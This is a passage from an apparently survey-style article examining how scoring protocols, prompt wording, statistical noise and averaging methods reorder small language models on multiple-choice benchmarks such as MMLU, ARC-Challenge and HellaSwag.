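Averaging over many benchmarks reduces some of this movement. Across the ten benchmarks, taking the better of the text and letter scores for each, Falcon-7B leads with 66.9%, followed by MPT-7B (65.6%), OLMo-7B (65.3%) and StableLM2-1.6B (65.1%), the same order as in the per-character column for ARC-Challenge. But the last three are within half a point of each other, so a small interaction between model and protocol on one or two benchmarks could still reorder them.

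Published ARC-Challenge results are also mixed. The 2024 paper on OLMo, which evaluated models zero-shot with PMI, puts Llama2-7B almost 5 points lower than the Open LLM Leaderboard does, yet both rank Llama2-7B first, then Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and RedPajama-7B. The Llama 2 paper ranks MPT-7B above Falcon-7B, but the two are only 0.2 points apart both there and on the leaderboard.

### Three versions of MMLU on one leaderboard

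In 2023, the LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper, which also prompted a wider comparison. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* tested three programs for running the benchmark. All three put five solved examples in the prompt and listed the options, but they scored different things.

- The original program, from the Berkeley team that made MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the largest. Meta had adapted this one.
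- HELM, Stanford's program, had the model write its most probable next token, which had to be the correct letter. In Hugging Face's illustration, a model's most probable token is "Zygote", so HELM marks it wrong even if the correct letter is the most probable of the four.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, in the version that the leaderboard then used, scored each letter together with the full text of its answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

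The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the harness omitted the opening line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options.

| Model | Harness (letter and text) | Original (letters) | HELM (written letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 52.7% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 37.7% | 47.0% | 47.1% |
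| Falcon-7B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2% | 35.1% | 33.9% |
| RedPajama-7B | 34.0% | 26.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3% | 26.2% | 25.6% |

Falcon-40B ranks first with the harness but third, behind two LLaMA models, with the original program and HELM. The rank correlation (tau) is 0.64 between the harness and the original program, compared with 0.86 between the original program and HELM, which both score only the answer letter.

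The three 7B models nearly tie in the harness, where Falcon-7B leads LLaMA-7B by 0.8 points and RedPajama-7B by 1.0. In the original program, LLaMA-7B leads Falcon-7B by 9.7 points. LLaMA-7B's score barely changes between the two programs, but Falcon-7B loses 9.6 points and RedPajama-7B loses 7.1, which leaves both close to chance. This fits their near-chance letter scores in Gu and colleagues' tests. LLaMA-7B's lead in the original program therefore reflects its ability to use letters more than any advantage in knowledge over Falcon-7B.

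The prompt wording also seems to matter. Given the same prompt, HELM's rule can't produce a higher score than the original rule, because a letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four answer letters. Yet Falcon-7B scores 2.4 points higher with HELM. The extra "Question:" in HELM's prompt, the order of the examples or some other difference in the code must explain the gap.

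Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score because it would bring out the most ability, but noted that restricting the model to four letters might help weaker models too much. The harness's maintainers eventually changed their program to match the original. This resolved the conflict with Meta's paper and moved the leaderboard to a protocol under which Falcon-7B and RedPajama-7B score almost the same as guessing.

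### Eleven models on altered versions of MMLU

The 2023 comparison covered only the differences between existing programs. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed one thing at a time and measured how far each change moved the ranking. They tested 11 models, four of them chat or instruction-trained, ranging from Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) to Llama2-70B. Most tests used MMLU without solved examples, and the baseline was ordinary letter scoring.

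The table shows the six models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The last row gives tau against the baseline for all 11 models.

| Model | Baseline letters | Rare symbols for A–D | Correct answer always B | Answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 61.1% | 47.6% | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 52.6% | 61.0% | 45.7% |
| Phi-2 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.5% | 48.3% | 54.7% | 43.5% |
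| Llama2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 43.3% | 69.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 41.8% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Tau, all 11 models | | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For the third column, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with uncommon characters such as "œ" and "§". Phi-2 lost almost 25 points and fell from sixth to tenth place among the 11 models, and Yi-6B fell from third to seventh. With text scoring, Yi-6B fell to eighth. Mistral-7B never moved by more than two places in these tests. They suspect that Yi-6B had overfit to the benchmark's usual format, but they couldn't check this because its training data are not public.

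Text scoring also narrows the spread among the small models. Their scores span 19 points at baseline but only 5 under text scoring, so the same amount of interaction between model and protocol is far more likely to reorder them. Five of the 15 pairs among these six models swap, giving a tau of 0.33, compared with 0.53 for the full list. The two strongest models, Yi-34B and Llama2-70B, keep first and second place.

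The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to eight places, comes from the test in which the correct answer is always B, where Llama2-7B-chat rises from tenth to second. The base model Llama2-7B moves even further when the correct answer is always A, from last place to first, with 66.4% against 66.2% for Yi-34B. No evaluator would build a benchmark with every answer in the same position, so these figures measure letter or position bias, not the effect of a realistic protocol choice. Text scoring, which is a realistic choice, moves models by at most five places.

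Some other results also deserve less weight. Shuffling the answer options gave a tau of 0.56 and moved Yi-6B from third to ninth, but this test used only 300 questions from three subjects, so part of the movement is probably chance. In another test, all five examples had the same correct letter, and four models, one from each family, were reported to lose between 12 and 28 points. But those losses compare scores on the same 300 questions with a baseline from all of MMLU, and the three subjects are harder than MMLU as a whole. Against the five-shot baseline for the same subjects, which the paper also reports, Phi-2 loses about 1 point on average and Llama2-7B about 4. The tau values reported for this test, from 0.64 to 0.86, have the same flaw.

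Many protocol changes barely moved the ranking. Replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:" in the five-shot prompt did not change the order of the 11 models (tau = 1). Taking the five examples from unrelated subjects gave a tau of 0.93 or 0.96, depending on the prompt.

The baselines' ranking also depends on whether the prompt includes five examples. Moving from zero-shot to five-shot swaps only 2 of 55 model pairs on MMLU with letters (tau 0.93), but 7 on ARC-Challenge with text scoring (tau 0.75). This fits the pattern that examples help text scoring on exam questions more than they help letter scoring. Zero-shot rankings are therefore an imperfect guide to five-shot ones.

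A protocol change can affect models very differently without reordering them much. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched ARC-Challenge from scoring answer text to scoring answer letters, Llama2-7B lost 3.9 points and Yi-34B gained 29.1, but only 4 of the 55 model pairs swapped order (Kendall's tau = 0.85). Models that were already stronger mostly gained more, which spread the scores out.

### Twenty-six configurations in 2026

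The models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 newer instruction-trained models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 questions: 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. None of the prompts included solved examples.

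Each model answered every question under 26 configurations. Twenty-four of them combine four prompt wordings with six option orders, and a program extracts the answer from the model's written response. The other two use text scoring with the per-token rule. The reference configuration has letter labels, options in their original order and a written answer.

The rankings under the other configurations have an average tau of 0.42 with the reference ranking, so about 29% of model pairs swap order. The lowest tau is −0.09. Four models come first under at least one configuration. Gemma4-31B comes first under 16 configurations, typically by about 180 questions, and Qwen3-14B under 8, typically by about 100. Llama-3.3-70B comes first under one, by one question, and Mixtral-8x7B under another, by three questions, both with text scoring. Mixtral-8x7B is eleventh in the reference ranking.

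These counts depend on how the grid is built. Each prompt wording appears six times, once for each order of the options, so a wording that suits one model gives it six wins. Six of Qwen3-14B's eight wins come from the wording that labels the options 1 to 4. A grid with one order per wording would show the same basic finding with much smaller counts.

None of the four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer ranks first, but their scores change a lot. The last three columns show the share of questions that a model gets right under every setting of one choice, with the other choices kept at their reference settings.

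| Model | Reference score | Lowest to highest | Right in all option orders | Right with all prompt wordings | Right with all scoring methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7% | 39.8–75.4% | 60.2% | 27.1% | 40.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 69.9% | 28.9–70.5% | 52.0% | 37.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 45.8–64.5% | 43.4% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 39.5–60.8% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 26.9% |

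Qwen3-4B leads Gemma4-E4B by 4.8 points in the reference configuration but trails it in 12 of the 26 configurations. Gemma4-E4B leads Llama-3.1-8B by 5.8 points in the reference configuration but trails it in 8. These gaps are wide for small-model comparisons, so near ties alone can't explain the changes in ranking.

Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most, because on average the models answer only 31% of the questions correctly under all three scoring methods, compared with 40% under every prompt wording and 60% under every option order. The scoring method had the largest effect on 9 of the 12 models, including three of the four small ones. For Qwen3-4B, prompt wording had a larger effect than the scoring method.

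However, the written answers come from prompts that list the options, while the text scores come from prompts that don't, so the measured difference combines the effect of seeing the options with the effect of scoring probabilities instead of written text. The study also never compares the probabilities of the answer letters, so it has no direct evidence on letter scoring as evaluators use it for base models.

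The program reads each answer by searching up to eight generated tokens for a single letter or digit, and it marks the answer wrong if it finds none. The best score is about 88% with plain letter labels but 63% with digit labels. Models that know the answers shouldn't lose 25 points because the labels changed, so some of the movement probably reflects whether a model replied in the expected form. Parupudi recorded the unreadable answers but left separating them from wrong ones to future work.

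The study claims that neighbouring models in the ranking are tied on the questions they both answer stably. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. For each neighbouring pair, between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 questions are stable for both models. Five of the 11 pairs have identical results on these questions, and four more differ on one.

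The definition of a stable question makes a tie likely. Two models can differ on a stable question only if one is always right and the other always wrong, which is rare for models of similar strength. A single bad configuration also removes most of the questions. Gemma4-31B scores 30.6% in its worst configuration, so it can be stably right on at most 30.6% of the questions. The result shows how few questions are stable across all configurations and is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

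TruthfulQA causes another distortion because its items list the correct answer first in the reference order. Llama-3.2-3B scored 19 points higher with the correct answer first than with it last. Without TruthfulQA, three models reach first place instead of four, and the average tau is almost unchanged at 0.41.

This study is indirect evidence about the five-shot scores of small base models. It confirms that models released since 2024 still change rank when the protocol changes, but the sizes of the shifts were measured on instruction-trained models answering without examples.

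### A reversal among six training collections

The closest evidence for small base models comes from the six Norwegian models that Qian and colleagues scored under two five-shot protocols. Each has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Four were trained on collections of Norwegian web pages (FineWeb2, HPLT 2.0, HPLT 3.0 and MADLAD-400), and the other two on English text translated into Norwegian by OPUS-MT and Tower-9B.

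Both protocols use the multiple-choice tasks of NorEval, a Norwegian benchmark, and take the best result over several prompt wordings. They differ in five ways.

| Choice | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Answer text | Answer letter |
| Length correction | None | Per character |
| Measure | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |
| Putting tasks on one scale | Chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score 1 | Distance from the task's average score, in standard deviations |
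| Averaging | Within each category of task, then across categories | Across all tasks equally |

At the end of training, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of datasets change order. MADLAD-400 ranks first under protocol A and last under protocol B, while the two machine-translated collections move from the bottom to the top. A developer choosing training data by these scores would pick web text under protocol A and translated text under protocol B.

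Since all five choices change together, the comparison can't show which one caused the reversal. The length correction should matter little, because the letters are all the same length. The switch from text to letters is a more likely cause. OLMo-7B-0424 needed about 400 billion training tokens before it began to answer MMLU questions by letter, and these much smaller models had been trained on 100 billion.

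The measure used in protocol B could make this worse. It is the probability of the correct letter among all the tokens in the vocabulary, whether or not that letter is more probable than the other three. Suppose one model gives each of the four letters a probability of 20% and another gives each 10%. Neither favors the right answer, but the first scores twice as high because it has learned to predict a letter. Measuring scores in standard deviations then enlarges such small differences, because a task on which the models barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ widely.

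If this explanation is correct, protocol B mainly ranks the collections by how well they teach the multiple-choice format, and protocol A better reflects what else the models learned. Qian and colleagues' recommendations favour text scoring for models of this size. But they have no independent measure of which collection is best, such as the performance of large models trained on each.

These two protocols are just one pair from the 1,488 possible multiple-choice setups that the study compares. A tau of −0.6 shows how much rankings can differ between two setups, but it is little evidence of how much they usually differ. Both setups are realistic, however. Developers use each of the ten options in the table, and a report could accurately describe either protocol as just "five-shot, multiple-choice".

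## When is a difference between two small models more than chance?

Some of the reversals in the published comparisons involve gaps of only one or two points. On a test of about a thousand questions, a gap that small can be luck, and a different set of equally hard questions might have put the other model ahead.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions of the same kind. The score is then an estimate of the accuracy that the model would reach on the whole set. The standard error measures how far off this estimate typically is. For answers marked right or wrong, it is

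SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 50% on the 500 questions of OpenBookQA has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. At 45% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, it is 1.5 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval. On ARC-Challenge that is about ±2.8 points, which matches the intervals that Biderman and colleagues print beside their scores.

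A model's written answers can differ from run to run because software often picks their tokens at random. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this source of chance and gives the same result every time, apart from rounding.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Most of the commonsense and science benchmarks consist of separate questions, but MMLU's are grouped by subject.

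### Comparing two models question by question

If all we have is two scores, A and B, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

For two models of similar strength, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times the standard error of either score. The last column below shows how large a gap must be to exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

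| Benchmark | Questions | Assumed accuracy | Standard error | Significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 50% | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 45% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| HellaSwag, sample of 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 75% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag, full set | 10,042 | 70% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.1 |

These thresholds are usually too strict because the two models answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the gap between them changes little. A paired comparison takes this into account. Let b be the share of questions that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

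SE(paired) = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the uncertainty. If two models are 2 points apart on ARC-Challenge and disagree on 20% of the questions, the paired standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the unpaired one.

Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation between the two models' results. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance, which is the square of the standard error. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

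The paired formula needs a record of which questions each model got right, or at least the values of b and c. Most published tables give only the scores, so readers have to use the unpaired formula. Miller recommends that reports include the paired standard error and the correlation.

### Testing a reversal

MPT-7B and StableLM2-1.6B swapped places on ARC-Challenge when the scoring method changed. The table shows the unpaired formula applied to the scores from Gu and colleagues.

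| Scoring | MPT-7B | StableLM2-1.6B | Gap | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, per character | 46.3% | 44.3% | 2.0 for MPT | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Text, PMI | 45.7% | 47.3% | 1.6 for StableLM2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Letters | 27.9% | 50.6% | 22.7 for StableLM2 | 2.0 | 11.6 |

Neither text-scoring gap is significant, and a paired test would probably not change that. The 2.0-point gap is 24 questions, which would be significant in a paired test only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 150 of the 1,172 questions. The limit for the PMI gap is about 85. Two models from different developers that each miss more than half the questions probably disagree more often than that. The models are therefore best treated as nearly tied under both the per-character rule and PMI, so a small change was enough to reverse their order.

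The gap between StableLM2-1.6B and MPT-7B under letter scoring is far too large to be chance. It is an effect of the protocol, since StableLM2-1.6B can answer by letter and MPT-7B can't.

A change of protocol can also turn a difference that could easily be chance into a clear gap. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo-7B-0424 leads Llama2-7B by 1.1 points (0.6 standard errors) when answers are scored by summed log-likelihood, but trails it by 9.2 points (4.9 standard errors) when that sum is divided by the answer's length in characters.

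### What a significance test doesn't cover

A significance test estimates whether a gap would hold on more questions of the same kind under the same protocol. It provides no evidence about whether the gap would survive a different protocol. Adding questions shrinks the standard error towards zero but doesn't shrink the effect of the protocol. This is how Sclar and colleagues could find Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B each significantly ahead of the other, depending on the protocol.

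When Gu and colleagues check their standard against small changes in the prompt, they treat the standard errors printed beside the results as a bound on how much a score is likely to vary. But they used the same questions with every prompt, so the standard error can't bound the effect of the prompt. Pythia-1B's score on OpenBookQA fell by 2.8 points under one variant, more than its standard error of 2.2.

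Evaluators with per-question records can test the effect of a protocol. For each question, they calculate the gap between the two models under each protocol and subtract one gap from the other. They then calculate the standard error of the average result. For MPT-7B and StableLM2-1.6B, this would show whether the 3.6-point swing between the two text rules is likely to recur on new questions.

### Chance in training

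Chance also affects comparisons between training datasets. Training starts from random parameter values, so training the same model twice on the same text gives two slightly different models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured this effect by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed that set those values.

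The table compares the standard deviation of scores between seeds, averaged over training, with the standard error from the choice of questions. Madaan and colleagues report 95% intervals, so the last column shows those intervals divided by 1.96 to make the two measures comparable.

| Benchmark | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
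| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| Social IQA | 46.7% | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| MMLU, text | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, letters | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |

If a developer trains one model on each of two text collections, the seeds alone would produce gaps on ARC-Challenge with a standard deviation of 0.80 × √2, or 1.1 points, so a gap below about 2.2 points could easily be luck. On HellaSwag, that threshold is 0.6 points. The true figures are probably higher, because all ten models saw the training text in the same order.

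MMLU with letter scoring is the only row where the seeds affect the score more than the choice of questions does. Its average score is close to chance, so we can infer little about the models' knowledge from the variation. Madaan and colleagues recommend text scoring for comparing training choices.

HellaSwag has the steadiest overall score in the table, but its individual questions are unusually unstable. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) studied eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model from *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of repeated training runs. With right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0, the result on a typical HellaSwag question had a standard deviation of 0.26 between seeds, compared with 0.07 on MMLU. They suggest that HellaSwag's wrong endings are so plausible to weak models that a small shift in probabilities changes the choice.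 The overall score stays steady because these changes mostly cancel over the test's 10,042 questions. If the changes are independent, the overall score should have a standard deviation of 0.26/√10,042, or about 0.26 percentage points, close to the 0.21 that Madaan and colleagues measured.

Scores also change during a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the ARC-Challenge score of a 1-billion-parameter model varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. They used this variation as a measure of noise that takes little compute, and compared it with the signal, the gap between the best and worst models in a group. They divided both by the average score.

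They then tested whether small models rank 25 collections of training text in the same order as larger models do. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that the small and large models rank the same way, so 50% is chance. Models of 150 million parameters predicted the 1-billion-parameter models' ranking with the following decision accuracy.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
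|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% |
| Social IQA | 5.5 | 55.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% |

Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly, but the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it across a wider set of benchmarks. The relationship is loose in the six rows, where HellaSwag has a higher ratio than ARC-Challenge but a lower decision accuracy.

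Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean score across all 30 benchmarks. Decision accuracy changed little on single benchmarks, rising 1.6 points on HellaSwag and falling 0.9 on Social IQA. A smaller test can also be better. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised MMLU's decision accuracy by 2.6 points.

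### How certain is a rank?

A leaderboard of 15 models contains 105 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about five "significant" differences. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, correct for this and combine the pairwise tests into an interval of plausible ranks for each model. They applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt.

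How certain the ranks were depended on what counted as the sample. When every answer to every prompt was a separate observation, each model had a single certain rank. When the 57 subjects were treated as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could be fourth. In virology, almost no model differed significantly from any other. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found similar variation in a wider collection of tests, where a typical model's best and worst subject ranks were five places apart.

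Treating the prompts as the sample gave nearly certain ranks again, even with only 57 prompts. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that subjects matter more than prompts. This holds when comparing a single subject with a single prompt, but a published MMLU score averages over all 57 subjects and normally uses a single prompt. Averaging over subjects cancels much of the variation between them but doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, so the prompt may still contribute a large share of the score's uncertainty.

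A significant difference can also be too small to matter. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. Some evaluators compute intervals for ranks with the bootstrap, which redraws the questions many times and ranks the models again each time. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

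### Averaging over benchmarks

The simplest summary of several benchmarks is the raw mean score, and averaging reduces chance error. For a model that scores about 65% on the ten benchmarks of Gu and colleagues, the standard error of the mean is roughly 0.45 points. The standard error of the gap between two such models is about 0.6 points when their answers are not paired by question. MPT-7B, OLMo-7B and StableLM2-1.6B have means within half a point of each other, so they are statistically tied. OpenBookQA has one tenth of the weight in the mean but contributes about a quarter of its variance because it has so few questions.

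A raw mean mixes tests with different chance levels. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the usual correction:

rescaled score = (score − chance level)/(100% − chance level)

If scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%, a score of 60% on a four-option test becomes 46.7%. Hugging Face adopted this rule for the second version of its leaderboard and described the result in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* as a fairer average.

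Rescaling also changes how much each test counts. A one-point lead becomes 2 points on a test with two options, 1.5 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.25 with five, so models that do well on two-option tests move up the rankings.

Another option is to average z-scores, which protocol B used in the Norwegian comparison. A z-score is a model's distance from the average model, measured in standard deviations. *ScoringBench* (2026), which evaluates models for tabular data, averages z-scores to remove differences in scale and difficulty between datasets.

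In the results of Gu and colleagues, the three methods lead to different conclusions about Qwen2-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B. Qwen2-1.5B scores higher on the exam-style tests, such as ARC-Challenge (68.6% to 57.2%), while DeepSeek-7B scores higher on HellaSwag and the two-option tests, such as WinoGrande (72.5% to 64.5%).

| Method | Leader | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.05 points |
| Rescaled by chance level | DeepSeek-7B | 1.3 points |
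| z-scores, relative to 15 base models | DeepSeek-7B | 0.14 standard deviations |
| z-scores, relative to the 8 weakest at letter scoring | Qwen2-1.5B | 0.26 standard deviations |

The last two rows use the same scores for both models and differ only in the comparison group. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation is 17.2 points across all 15 models but 5.6 across the eight that score near chance with letters, so Qwen2-1.5B's 11.4-point lead is about three times as large in z-scores computed over the smaller group. Adding or removing other models can therefore reverse the order of two models ranked by z-scores, even if their own scores don't change.

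The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar limitation of its method, which rescales each benchmark between the scores of a weaker and a stronger reference model. The model's developers replaced the stronger reference as their work progressed and compare averages only when the references are the same.

The averaging method doesn't always matter. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, combined three category scores for 26 models with arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The arithmetic and geometric rankings each correlated with the harmonic ranking at 0.995 or higher, and no model moved more than three places.

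## Does a high score show commonsense or science knowledge?

A model's lead can be statistically significant and hold under every averaging method without coming from commonsense or science knowledge. One way to check is to delete the question and score the model again. If it still picks the right answers, it is getting them from the options or from memory.

### Scores without the question

Holtzman and colleagues ran this check alongside their scoring rules, ranking the options by log-likelihood after the neutral prompt alone, which is the quantity that PMI subtracts. The table compares the result with ordinary summed log-likelihoods for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). Neither column corrects for length, so they differ only in whether the prompt included the question.

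| Benchmark | Chance level | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% |

On HellaSwag, the model scores 32.6 points above chance, and 18.5 of those points remain when the passage is removed. For the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, 6.1 of 9.5 points remain. On ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, choosing the likeliest phrase is right less often than guessing at random, so a preference for common wording lowers the score.

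In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer, mostly small models. They scored HellaSwag's endings with the per-token rule, first with the passage and then without it.

| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 70% | 52% | 71% |
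| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 66% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Granite 3.1, 1B | 62% | 47% | 72% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Pythia, 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 65% |
| PleIAs, 1B | 41% | 34% | 69% |

All ten models stay above chance on HellaSwag without the passage, and only the last two swap places in the ranking. Better language models may simply be better at choosing endings both with and without the passage, but in that case the ranking is not evidence that the leading models understand the passages best.

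On about 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending without seeing the passage. Ten models guessing independently would all be right on about one question in a million. The machine-written wrong endings contain many clues to the correct answer. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every question, and it found that 85% had wrong endings that were implausible in themselves. One recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Length is another clue, as Llama 3.2 1B gets 72% right when the correct ending is the longest and 59% otherwise.

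On average, about 68% of choices stay the same without the passage, and Chizhov and colleagues infer that the passage plays no decisive role in those cases. That inference is too strong, because a model may use the passage and still pick the ending it would have picked without it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites a HellaSwag score of up to 70% without the question, but notes that a model given the question need not rely on such shortcuts.

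A model can also answer many PIQA questions from the options alone. Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4% with the goal and 77.1% without it, where chance is 50%. This fits PMI's poor results on PIQA, since PMI discounts the information in the options themselves. On WinoGrande, the same model fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, about chance, because the options are single words that give no clue to the answer on their own.

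Letter scoring shows a model all the options together, which gives it another way to answer without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large models only the options and asked for a written answer. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. The researchers argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the benchmark, since a model can sometimes work out the missing question. In the ARC reasoning they examined, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

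Other successes were shallower. Shown only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine as the only item not found in a kitchen. This was the right answer, because the question was about exothermic reactions, which release heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly. Working out the missing question takes some science knowledge that spotting the odd one out doesn't require. The model can't use either strategy under text scoring, because it sees one option at a time. High text scores without the question must therefore come from the wording of each option or from memory.

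### Ranking statements instead of answers

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) kept the content of the questions but removed the exam format. They used the model gpt-oss-20b to turn 88,910 questions from ten datasets, including ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, into statements, one for each answer option. For example, "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" becomes "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by each answer in turn.

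They then ran 95 models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on each statement by itself. The statement with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's choice. For a statement with the tokens x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)])

Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more predictable. Ranking by perplexity is the per-token rule applied to the whole sentence, including the words that the statements share. Suppose the answer comes last, after s shared tokens with an average log-probability of −c. If the answer has m tokens and a log-likelihood of S, the average for the sentence is

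−c + (S + cm)/(s + m)

An answer token therefore raises its statement's score if it is more predictable than the average shared token, and lowers it otherwise. A correct answer in rare words, such as "whirlpool bath", is still at a disadvantage.

Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and then levelled off, and instruction training made little difference to it. In the prompted test, each model saw the question with lettered options and wrote its answer. Small models often did much worse on this test than on the statements, but prompted accuracy rose steeply with size, and large models did far better when prompted. The size at which models began to do better on the prompted test was smaller for instruction-trained models than for base models.

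Gu and colleagues find the same crossover between text and letter scores in their five-shot results. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that gains under prompting come at least as much from a better ability to turn preferences into answers as from better knowledge.

As a control, they gave 51 of the models a prompt with the question and all the options, then scored the probability of each option's text. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as the prompted ones (p = 0.58 for a difference in slope), which they take as evidence that ordinary multiple-choice likelihood scoring measures much the same thing as prompting. But a non-significant difference does not show that the slopes are equal, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.54. The control also used the hybrid layout, whereas ordinary text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and is probably closer to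 the statement test.

The prompts had no solved examples, which puts small base models at a disadvantage. The datasets also included training questions. The ARC set has 7,698 questions, more than twice as many as the two test sets combined. If developers used some of the training questions for instruction training, prompted scores would rise for reasons unrelated to scale.

### Do models prefer famous answers?

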